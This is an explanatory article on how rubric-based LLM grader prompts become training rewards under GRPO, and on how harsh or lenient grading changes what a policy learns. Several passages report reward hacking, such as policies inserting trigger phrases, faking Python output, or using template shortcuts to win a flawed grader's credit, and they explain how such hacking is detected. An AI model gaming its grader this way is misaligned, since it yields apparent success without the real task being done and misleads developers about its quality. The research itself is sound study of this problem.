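# How role and rubric framing in grader prompts shifts what models are trained toward

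## What is a grader prompt, and how does it become a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final result with an answer key or running the model's code against a suite of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many useful tasks have no answer key, though. Two doctors can explain the same blood test equally well with hardly a sentence in common, so an automatic comparison of texts can't separate good explanations from bad ones.

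An older solution is to collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a separate scoring model to predict them. This takes many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such scoring models tend to overfit superficial features like length and formatting. A newer approach has a second language model mark the answers by following written instructions. The model being trained is called the policy. The model that marks its answers is the grader (also called a judge or verifier), and the full text of its instructions is the grader prompt.

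It is hard to tell from outside how much large developers rely on this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that production systems increasingly use criteria of this kind, and adds that developers often document the practice only in part. By editing some text, a developer can change what the policy earns reward for, which makes the method attractive and the wording worth studying. The survey lists prompt sensitivity among the field's established findings and notes that the wording, formatting and output format of the instructions can all affect the scores.

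### The parts of a grader prompt

Here is a short invented example.

> You are a strict physics teaching assistant. Mark the student's answer to the question below.
>
> Question: Why does a steel ship float?
>
> Criteria: (1) States that the ship pushes aside water weighing as much as the ship (weight 5). (2) Explains that the air in the hull makes the ship as a whole less dense than water (weight 3). (3) Points out that the same steel in a solid lump would sink (weight 2).
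>
> For each criterion, give 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it does not. A weighted average of 0.6 or more counts as correct.
>
> Return a JSON object with one mark per criterion and a one-sentence reason for each.

It has six parts, and real prompts vary in every one of them.

- The role line is the opening sentence, which casts the grader as somebody. The real ones are mostly blander than "strict physics teaching assistant". Gunjal and colleagues open with "You are an expert evaluator", and so do Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.
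- The question gives the grader the task that the answer responds to. Some prompts add a model answer for comparison.
- The rubric is the list of criteria, here with weights. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write one for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric puts weight 5 on recommending about 150 mEq, weight 4 on explaining why a partial correction is safer, and only weight 2 on interpreting the base deficit.
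- The credit scale fixes which marks are possible. The 0.5 in the ship prompt is partial credit. Mahmoud and colleagues allow none: their grader answers yes or no, and a criterion with several requirements fails if any one is missing, except that an answer need not cover every item in a list that follows "such as" or "for example".
- The pass mark is the score at or above which an answer counts as correct. It often sits outside the prompt, as a setting in the surrounding software. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service that the company is now phasing out, has an example in which an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" to the model answer earns 0.5 and the pass mark is also 0.5. If the threshold is inclusive, somewhat similar is good enough.
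- The output format lets a program read the marks. This can matter more than it looks. In OpenAI's system any reply that is not a number becomes a zero, so a grader that answers in prose can fail a perfectly good answer.

### From marks to a reward

The training algorithm needs a single number per answer, and the ship prompt yields three. Aggregation is the rule that turns the many marks into one reward. The most common rule is a normalised weighted sum:

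R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here R is the reward, i numbers the criteria in the rubric, wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, sᵢ is the answer's mark on that criterion, and Σ means "add up over all criteria". An answer that fully meets criteria 1 and 2 and half meets criterion 3 gets (5 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.9. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so that a question with twenty criteria does not count for more than a question with seven. Gunjal and colleagues observe that an answer key is the simplest case, with one criterion, a weight of 1, and a mark that a program can assign without a grader.

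The formula leaves some choices open. One is how to set the mark sᵢ. Some systems use the probability that the grader assigns to a "yes" instead of a grade it wrote down, although, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident verdicts push that probability so close to 0 or 1 that the result is nearly a yes-or-no mark again. Another choice is how to score faults. Suppose the ship rubric also had a fourth item, "Claims that steel is lighter than water", with weight −2. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives credit for avoiding the fault and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts the weight of a fault that the answer commits, divides by the sum of the positive weights only, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A blank answer, which commits no fault, would earn 2/12, or about 0.17,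 under the first method and 0 under the second.

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation, because the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula outside the grader adds up the results. In what they call implicit aggregation, the grader receives the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and returns one overall score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. They prompt the grader to consider all the criteria "holistically".

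Explicit and implicit aggregation differ in how a strength on one criterion offsets a weakness on another. Explicit aggregation uses weights that anyone can read. In implicit aggregation, the grader makes the tradeoff internally, so a change in the prompt's wording could shift it without any visible change to a weight. The distinction doesn't depend on the number of calls to the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues send the entire rubric in a single message and still aggregate explicitly, because the grader returns a separate verdict on every item and the verdicts are summed afterwards. When they graded each criterion separately on a set of medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest trained models overall from implicit aggregation, and describe fixed weights as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

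### One training step

The training algorithm uses the reward for each answer to adjust the policy. Many of the experiments on grading use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, about the same size as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, and uses that estimate to distinguish good results from ordinary ones. GRPO avoids training this second network by having the policy answer the same question several times and comparing the answers' rewards.

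In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments a step goes as follows. The policy, a model with seven billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to one question, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, marks each of them. The software turns the marks into rewards. GRPO then computes an advantage for every answer:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Aⱼ is the advantage of answer j, Rⱼ is its reward, mean(R) is the average reward in the group, and std(R) is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how spread out they are. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

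Take four answers to the ship question instead of sixteen:

| Answer | Marks on criteria 1, 2, 3 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, with a vague remark about solid steel | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B: displacement only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: air in the hull and the solid lump, no displacement | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D: one vague remark about solid steel | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

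The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. Training makes answer A more likely and D less likely, while B and C have no effect. C ties with B even though it never states the central principle, because its two lesser points add up to the same five units of weight in the weighted sum. Training experiments would have to show whether policies learn to rely on such points. If the software instead used the pass mark of 0.6 and gave a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, only A would pass, and training would push B down as hard as D.

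In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. The vague remark in A therefore becomes more likely, along with the good physics around it. To keep a single step from going too far, the algorithm caps how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of itself.

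Only differences within the group count, so some changes in marking cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With pass-or-fail rewards and sixteen answers, a passing answer has an advantage of 1 if half the group passes, and about 3.9 if it is the only one that passes. A mistaken pass on a hard question can therefore have almost four times the advantage of a deserved pass on a question of medium difficulty.

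### When the marks are wrong

A grader makes a false positive when it gives credit that a trusted judge would refuse. For example, an answer might say only that "the water holds the ship up" and get credit for criterion 1, although it never mentions the weight of the water pushed aside. A grader makes a false negative when it refuses credit that a trusted judge would give. It might give 0 to an answer that says "the sea it shoves out of the way is as heavy as the boat", perhaps because the answer doesn't use textbook language. A grader is lenient if its rewards over many answers are higher on average than a trusted judge's, even if it is too harsh on a few of them. An example is a grader whose rewards average 0.7 on a hundred answers for which experienced physics teachers would average 0.55.

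All of these definitions depend on a trusted reference grader, which checks the training grader's marks but has no part in the training itself. It can be a group of human experts or one or more stronger models. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but they do not treat its judgments as the truth. Compared with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100. That is roughly how well human experts agree with each other on similar benchmarks.

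Graders differ a lot in how often they agree with that panel's majority vote. GPT-4o-mini, the grader in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, agreed on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science. In science, 19.8% of all its verdicts were false positives and 4.4% were false negatives. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of criteria in both fields. Qwen3-30B-A3B was very lenient, giving false credit on 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly withholding it on 1.0%. All the graders used the same instructions, so these gaps come from the models and not from the prompt.

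Training can amplify a grader's predictable false positives. Suppose the grader marks criterion 3 as met whenever the words "solid lump" appear. Some answers will contain the phrase by chance and earn slightly more reward than others in their group, so GRPO will make the phrase more common. After enough steps, the policy may write "unlike a solid lump" in every answer about floating, even where it makes no sense. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task better. It can happen without any intention on the policy's part. To detect it, OpenAI suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, since a policy that has hacked its grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts.

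Even a flawless grader would not rule this out. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish errors in applying the rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. The ship rubric's three criteria don't penalise length or irrelevant claims, so a policy could pad its answers with irrelevant claims without lowering its score.

Studying a grader's scores takes much less work than studying training. A researcher can rewrite a role line, re-grade a thousand stored answers in an afternoon and report that the average fell. But a change in scores doesn't necessarily change what a policy learns. If the new role line lowered every reward by 0.1, the advantages would stay the same, and the policy would learn the same things. Error rates can also change during training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured theirs on answers from a policy that had not yet begun this training, which shifts answers towards whatever the grader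 scores too highly. A flaw that affects one answer in a hundred at the start could affect most of them by the end, or the policy might never learn to exploit it. Measuring the effect on the trained policy takes at least two training runs that differ only in the grading instructions, and a reference grader to compare the resulting policies.

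## When does a harsher or kinder grader change what a model learns?

Suppose a grader marks proofs out of 7, and the policy's four answers to one problem earn 2, 3, 5 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, so the advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. If a developer then edits the grader prompt and the grader becomes harsher or kinder, the training may or may not change, depending on how the marks change.

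| Change in marking | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 5, 6 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| One more point for every answer | 3, 4, 6, 7 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Half the points for every answer | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Three more points, with a cap at 7 | 5, 6, 7, 7 | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Five more points, with a cap at 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
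| Zero for every answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pass mark of 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Pass mark of 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| Two more points for the second answer only | 2, 5, 5, 6 | −1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1.00 |

Adding one point to every answer's score has no effect, because the mean rises by one point too. Adding three points would also have no effect if the scale didn't end at 7. Because it does, the two best answers tie at 7, and the policy no longer learns which of them is better. Training also pushes the weakest answer down harder than before, even though its score has risen.

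With five more points, every answer gets full marks. The advantage formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage zero. A grader so harsh that it gives every answer zero has the same effect.

A pass mark turns each score into a pass or a fail before training uses it. With a pass mark of 5, the two best answers get the same reward. With a pass mark of 6, training pushes the answer that scored 5 down as hard as the one that scored 2. The specific reward values for passing and failing don't matter, so 0.9 for a pass and 0.3 for a fail would give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

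A pass mark also makes uniform shifts matter again. Suppose a harsh role line takes two points off every answer, lowering marks of 2, 3, 5 and 6 to 0, 1, 3 and 4. A system that trains on the raw marks would learn exactly what it learned before. With a pass mark of 5, the system would have learned from two passes and two fails, but now every answer fails and it learns nothing from this problem. If the pass mark is 6, a kinder grader that adds one point to each original mark raises the third answer from 5 to 6, so training makes that answer more likely instead of less likely.

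### Why uniform changes cancel

Let the new reward be R′ = aR + b, where b is a shift and a is a positive rescaling. The group's mean becomes a × mean(R) + b and its standard deviation becomes a × std(R), so

(R′ − mean(R′)) / std(R′) = (aR − a × mean(R)) / (a × std(R)) = (R − mean(R)) / std(R).

*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives this proof. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models to inspect large images, points out that a and b can differ between groups. A grader prompt could therefore be two points harsher on geometry and one point kinder on algebra without changing any advantage, as long as no mark reaches either end of the scale.

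For the same reason, some aggregation choices don't matter. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Dropout* that dividing by the total weight of the criteria makes no difference to standard GRPO, since every answer in the group has the same divisor. The two formulas for scoring faults in the ship rubric are shifted and rescaled versions of each other, so they also produce the same advantages unless the limit at 0 applies. When it does, an answer that meets no criterion and commits the fault would tie with a blank answer under the formula with the limit, but rank below it under the other.

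The argument holds only if the grader uses the same instructions for every answer in a group. Yang and colleagues' method randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, but it leaves out the same ones for every answer to a question. If a system graded half of a group with a strict prompt and half with a lenient one, the leniency wouldn't cancel out, and the system would reward answers for happening to get the lenient prompt.

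Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes only shifts and rescalings, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes. If a strict grader takes two points off any proof with a gap, and only the best of the four has none, marks of 2, 3, 5 and 6 become 0, 1, 3 and 6. The order stays the same, but the third answer's advantage falls from 0.63 to 0.22 and the best answer's rises to 1.53.

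Leniency can do more damage when it varies from answer to answer. In the last row of the table, the grader gives the second answer two extra points, perhaps because it sounds confident. The average mark rises by only half a point, less than in the harmless case where every answer gained one, but training now makes a weak answer more likely instead of less likely. With four extra points, that answer would have the highest mark in the group.

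The other three answers' advantages also change in that row, although their marks don't. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this with a real grader in *SetGRPO*. They froze groups of answers from a model in training and had the same grader score each group twice. When the grader scored a single answer differently the second time, the advantages changed across the whole group, and the two sets of advantages could push the policy in conflicting directions.

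### Choosing a grader by its advantages

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to choose a grader in *QED-Nano*. They were training a small, four-billion-parameter model to write proofs for Olympiad problems, and the grader was to mark each proof from 0 to 7 using a rubric for that problem. To compare candidate graders, they collected 438 solutions with human marks. They also used four solutions to each of 60 problems from their own training set, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference.

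To compare a candidate grader with the reference, they subtracted each grader's average mark for the problem from its marks, then measured the mean absolute difference between the two sets of results. They did this because a constant shift between two graders' marks has no effect on GRPO, so it shouldn't count against a candidate.

Suppose the reference marks for the four answers are 2, 3, 5 and 6. A grader that gives every answer one point too many is off by 1 point on average, and a grader that overrates only the second answer by two points is off by 0.5. The second grader looks better on raw marks. Qu and colleagues' measure gives the first grader an error of 0 and the second an error of 0.75, correctly ranking the first as better for training.

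Their measure doesn't divide by the standard deviation, though. A grader that halves every mark also gets an error of 0.75, even though standard GRPO would train the model the same way. The measure therefore slightly overstates the error of graders that use a narrow range of marks. Qu and colleagues used it to compare five grader prompts and several models. On their own problems, GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 points and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B had 1.16, so they trained with the cheaper 20B model.

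### Where the rule breaks down

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when marks are nearly equal. If a kind grader gives 7, 7, 7 and 6.9, the last answer's advantage is −1.73, the same as if its mark were 6 or 0. A lenient grader that gives every answer slightly less than full marks therefore makes its minor deductions count as much as serious errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that this amplifies noise when scores are close together and unreliable. In its experiments with a learned scoring model, dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers.

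The effect isn't always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a run with finely graded rewards that diverged after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally on the same kind of reward once the method controlled for length. The paper calls the amplification a worst case.

**Variants without the division.** *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares standard GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The recipe for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) also skips the division, to avoid inflating the advantages on questions that are much too easy or too hard. Adding the same amount to every mark still leaves the advantages unchanged, but rescaling the marks now changes them. Halving the marks 2, 3, 5 and 6 halves the advantages, from −2, −1, 1 and 2 to −1, −0.5,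 0.5 and 1. If this happens on every question, the effect is much like changing the size of the training step. If strict instructions narrow the spread of marks only on hard questions, those questions count for less in training.

The strictness of the pass mark also matters more in these variants. Bay and Yearick show that with pass-or-fail rewards, a question's influence on the policy is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards in GRPO and to the square of that in Dr. GRPO. If a stricter pass mark lets through one of sixteen answers instead of eight, the question's influence falls by about half in GRPO and about three quarters in Dr. GRPO, other things being equal.

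**Length penalties and other added rewards.** Developers often add a second term to the reward, such as a bonus for brevity. Suppose one answer gets 6 for quality and 1 for brevity, and another gets 3 for each. The first wins 7 to 6. If a harsher grader halves the quality marks, the second wins 4.5 to 4. *MO-GRPO* proves that such reversals are possible whenever the algorithm adds up the rewards before normalising them. Rescaling the grader's marks doesn't cancel out here, although shifting them all by the same amount still does.

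A lenient pass mark can change the effect of a length penalty. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the model Metis-1.6, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 for a longer correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.375, so a long correct answer scores above average. If 12 are correct, the average is 0.56, so a long correct answer scores below average and training makes it less likely. This changes when more than two thirds of the group is correct. In the Metis run, groups crossed that threshold because the policy had improved. With a lenient grader, they would cross it sooner, and training would start to discourage long correct answers even though the length rule hadn't changed.

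When a grader gives every answer in a group the same mark, only the added reward terms affect the advantages. In *ViRA*'s example, twelve answers earn the same mark and one takes a small penalty for an extra zoom into the image. That answer's advantage is −3.32 however small the penalty is, while a plainly wrong answer in a group where half are right gets only −1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds the same effect in groups where every attempt failed. A small bonus for something other than success was scaled up to full-sized advantages, and lowering its weight didn't help. A very kind or very harsh grader can therefore let a term the developer meant as a tiebreaker determine what the model learns.

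*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PPO mixes the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from an earlier copy of itself, into the rewards, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the marks, which removes the grader's scale, so the scale can't upset the balance between the rewards and the penalty. Without that division, halving the marks halves the grader's influence but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the policy stays closer to where it started. If all the marks tie, only the penalty is left, and it pulls the policy back. Many recipes, including those for Olmo 3 and QED-Nano, now avoid the issue by dropping the penalty.

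**Discarding groups.** A group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to training, so some methods, such as DAPO, discard it. Olmo 3 does too, and brings in other questions to keep the batch full. With eight answers per question and a pass rate of 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred has equal rewards. At a pass rate of 95%, about two in three do. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates. Under these methods, the grader's leniency affects which questions the policy trains on. A kinder grader would cause more of the easy questions to be discarded and move training towards the hard ones, and a harsher grader would do the opposite.

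Filtering problems before training has a similar effect. Qu and colleagues removed problems on which the untrained model already scored 0.7 or more, and those on which it never succeeded. Both cut-offs are absolute, so a grader that added one point to every score could change which problems remain, even though the advantages on any given problem would be the same.

Some methods don't compare rewards within a group. PPO, for example, uses a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. If a new grader prompt adds a point to every mark halfway through training, the predictions are a point too low until the network adjusts, and mediocre answers look better than expected. In GRPO, the group average rises by a point immediately, so the change cancels. *ViRA* proposes comparing rewards across many inputs, which keeps small penalties small. Adding the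 same amount to every reward in the batch still cancels under this method, but rescaling the rewards changes the size of the advantages.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn to trigger

So far the grader has been harsh or kind in a regular way. Real graders also make mistakes, and some of these behave much like a uniform change. Suppose a grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, entirely at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The group average absorbs the 0.2, and the gap between right and wrong shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, write this gap as

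J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate),

with the first rate counted over wrong answers and the second over right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out what follows for training. The policy learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing at J = 0, and gets worse when J is negative.

In some experiments, models learn well despite many random grading errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, and a seven-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed with 30% flipped, which the formula doesn't predict. Flipping the rewards of single answers also did more harm than flipping whole groups, and flipping 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. Even when J is positive, it doesn't fully determine the result. At the same J of 0.3, a code-writing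 model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so random leniency did somewhat more harm than random harshness.

Grader errors that depend on the answer can change what a policy learns, because the policy can change its answers to take advantage of them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on sums with decimals and built errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Then they made the checker pass any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write fake code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

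In another of their runs, the checker accepted answers that were close to the correct one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote. Almost every group then had full marks, so learning stalled, as it does when a group scores 7, 7, 7 and 7. The checker's rule hadn't changed since the start, but the policy had shifted toward wrong answers that the rule accepted.

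A grader that is harsher on some answers than others is usually less dangerous, but it also shapes the model's behaviour. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

Yang and colleagues detect reward hacking by distinguishing a fixed grader bias from one the policy can exploit. They score the policy every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger reference grader. If the training grader is kinder by a constant amount, the gap between the two scores should stay the same. In their medical run, the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points, and after about step 240 the reference grader's scores fell while the training grader's kept rising. A constant bias in either grader can't produce that pattern, but it could arise if the reference grader's errors changed as the policy did. They therefore also checked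 which criteria the training grader was wrongly crediting, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in the answers.

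## Does giving the grader a role change its marks?

Giving a grader a role, such as telling it that it is a harsh grader, usually had little effect when researchers tested the grader alone. In the same tests, the rules about credit that people write alongside the role sometimes made the grading much worse. Researchers have mostly not tested what happens when a policy is trained on the marks.

### Two exams, each marked by two people

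*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used two practical exams from a university in Saudi Arabia. In one, 570 students wrote computer vision code for 35 points. In the other, 1,038 students on a different course wrote machine learning code for about 65 points, including bonuses. Two teaching assistants had independently marked every submission.

The graders were 17 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with 7 to 480 billion parameters, plus closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each question, a grader received the rubric, a model solution, a breakdown of the points for each task, and the student's code. It returned a score and a written rationale. The code was not run, and the researchers had removed its saved output, so the grader had to judge whether a program would work by reading it. The team tested 171 combinations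 of model, prompt and settings on the vision exam and 162 on the machine learning exam.

Their main measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the grader's total for a student and the average of the two human totals. If the humans give 24 and 28 and the grader gives 21, the grader is off by 5. They also report the bias, which keeps the sign of each gap, so a grader that marks too low has a negative bias.

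The two humans differed from each other by 2.61 points on average on the vision exam and by 5.13 on the machine learning exam. Habibullah and colleagues use these figures as the human baseline. The comparison flatters the graders a little, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their individual quirks. For the best graders they therefore added a fairer test:

d = ½(|AI − G₁| + |AI − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

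Here AI is the grader's total, and G₁ and G₂ are the two human totals. If the humans give 24 and 28 and the grader gives 25, d is ½(1 + 3) − 4 = −2. A negative average d means the grader disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. The best set-up on the vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral role, had an error of 1.64 and an average d of −0.54.

A grader counted as usable if its error was below 8 points on the vision exam or 15.7 on the machine learning exam. Both limits are generous, at 3.07 times the human baseline. For comparison, giving every student zero on the vision exam produces an error of about 26.

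### What the strict preamble did

The default role line was "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The "strict" preamble replaced it with three sentences. The first called the grader a "HARSH teaching assistant". The second told it to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete or buggy or that departed from the rubric. The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

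On the vision exam, this preamble pushed 14 of the 17 open-weight models out of the usable range. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave nearly every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 points out of 35. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's marks still separated students to some degree, but they averaged 5.75, about 20 points below the human average.

Bigger models weren't reliably safer. The error of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02. Of the three models that stayed in range, only Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, barely changed, from 3.14 to 3.78. Qwen3-235B rose from 4.09 to 7.32, and a small Qwen model ended at 7.92, just inside the limit. Every model above 106 billion parameters came from the Qwen family, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or family protected the two largest.

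The team also tried two milder preambles, "rigorous" and "exacting", which asked for precision with the rubric but had no rule about withholding credit. Each pushed only 2 of 13 open-weight models out of range.

### The role line or the credit rules?

To find out which sentence did the damage, Habibullah and colleagues kept the harsh role line and added the two credit rules separately and together. These are the errors on the vision exam:

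| Instructions | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral role line | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| Harsh role line only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| Harsh role line and minimum-score rule | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| Harsh role line and ban on partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| All three sentences | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

The role line alone raised the error by less than two points in each model. The ban on partial credit was enough to make Mistral and Llama stop grading, and the minimum-score rule harmed Qwen more.

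A small change in error can hide a larger change in marks, though. With only the harsh role line, Qwen's average mark fell by about 2 points and Mistral's by about 3, but Llama's rose by about 4, the opposite of what the wording suggests. Llama had been marking more than 5 points too low under the neutral role, and the word "HARSH" brought its average to within a point of the humans'.

Two further checks support this. Replacing "strict but fair" with "harsh but fair" in the default role line, with no credit rules, changed the error by less than 0.8 points in all five models tested. When the prompt kept the two credit rules but called the grader "FAIR", Mistral's error was still 25.05.

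The paper is mostly right that the credit rules are responsible and the adjective isn't, but its results show some interaction between them. With both credit rules in place, GLM-4-32B had an error of 9.66 as a harsh assistant and 6.41 as a fair one. On the machine learning exam, the same change of adjective reduced Mistral's error from 17.29 to 8.63 and GLM-4-32B's from 12.18 to 6.74. The paper's summary compares "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" and "FAIR" with each other, and those differ less. So a harsh tone can increase the error under a harsh rule even when it has little effect on its own.

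A small test on a closed model offers some support. A practitioner's blog post, mpt.solutions' *the grader was right and the students quit anyway*, describes Claude Sonnet 5 grading 72 answers with known verdicts, once as a warm teaching assistant and once as a strict examiner who gives no benefit of the doubt. Overall accuracy differed by one answer, and under both prompts the model marked the same 3 of 24 partly correct answers as incorrect. The tone of the feedback did change. A test with 72 cases could easily miss a modest effect, but it would have caught anything like the collapse on the vision exam.

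### Zero marks with good reasons attached

Some of the zeros contradicted their accompanying explanations. Both human graders gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first vision question. Under the strict preamble, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0, even though its rationale included credit for most of the individual tasks, adding up to 10 points.

Habibullah and colleagues read the rationales from two models to see how common this was. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on that question, but awarded some points in 20% of the rationales for those zeros. Qwen3-Coder-30B did the same in 43% of its 357 zeros. A developer who checked only the rationales would have thought many of these answers were earning partial credit, while training would have used the zeros.

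The error figure alone can't distinguish this from other kinds of failure. The researchers therefore looked at students who got zero on the first question and asked how many of them got points on the second. They sorted 19 strict runs (the 17 open-weight models and two Gemini models) into three patterns:

- **Blanket zeroing**, in five runs. A student with zero on one question almost always had zero on the next as well. Llama-3.1-8B is the extreme case.
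- **Selective zeroing**, also in five runs. The grader gave many zeros on the first question but went on awarding points on the second. Of the 357 students to whom Qwen3-Coder-30B gave zero on the first question, 77% got something on the second.
- **Uniform severity**, in nine runs. Marks fell with few or no extra zeros. Gemma-3-27B gave nobody zero on the first question, yet its error reached 11.55. Five of these nine runs stayed in the usable range.

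Conflicting instructions don't fully explain the selective pattern. The rubric requires partial credit and the preamble bans it, so the score could follow one and the rationale the other. In that case, removing the detailed breakdown of points should ease the conflict and improve the marks, but doing so under the preamble made them worse in all five models tested on the vision exam, by 6.42 points in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.15 in Gemma-3-27B. Under the neutral role, removing the breakdown changed the error by at most 0.85.

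The breakdown may have been keeping the score up by giving the grader subtotals above zero to add. The experiment can't settle this, because the rubric table stayed in the prompt and the conflict never fully went away. On the machine learning exam, removing the breakdown hurt two of the same five models and barely affected the other three. Habibullah and colleagues say they classified the failures but did not explain them.

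In their results for the machine learning exam, Mistral's error was 26.03 with the harsh role line and the ban on partial credit. Adding the minimum-score rule lowered it to 17.29, which is also puzzling because the rule should have made the grading even harsher.

### When harshness improves the marks

On the machine learning exam, the same strict preamble made ten open-weight models worse at grading and seven better. Four left the usable range, including Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave every student zero. But Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell from 11.12 to 5.58.

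The preamble tended to help on this exam because 15 of the 17 models marked it too generously under the neutral role. Qwen3-Coder-30B had been giving 10.44 points too many on average, and the preamble lowered its marks by roughly that amount. Across the 16 models that kept grading, the preamble tended to help more when a model had been more generous (a correlation of −0.73 between the bias under the neutral role and the change in error). On the vision exam, where most models already marked too low, it helped none of them.

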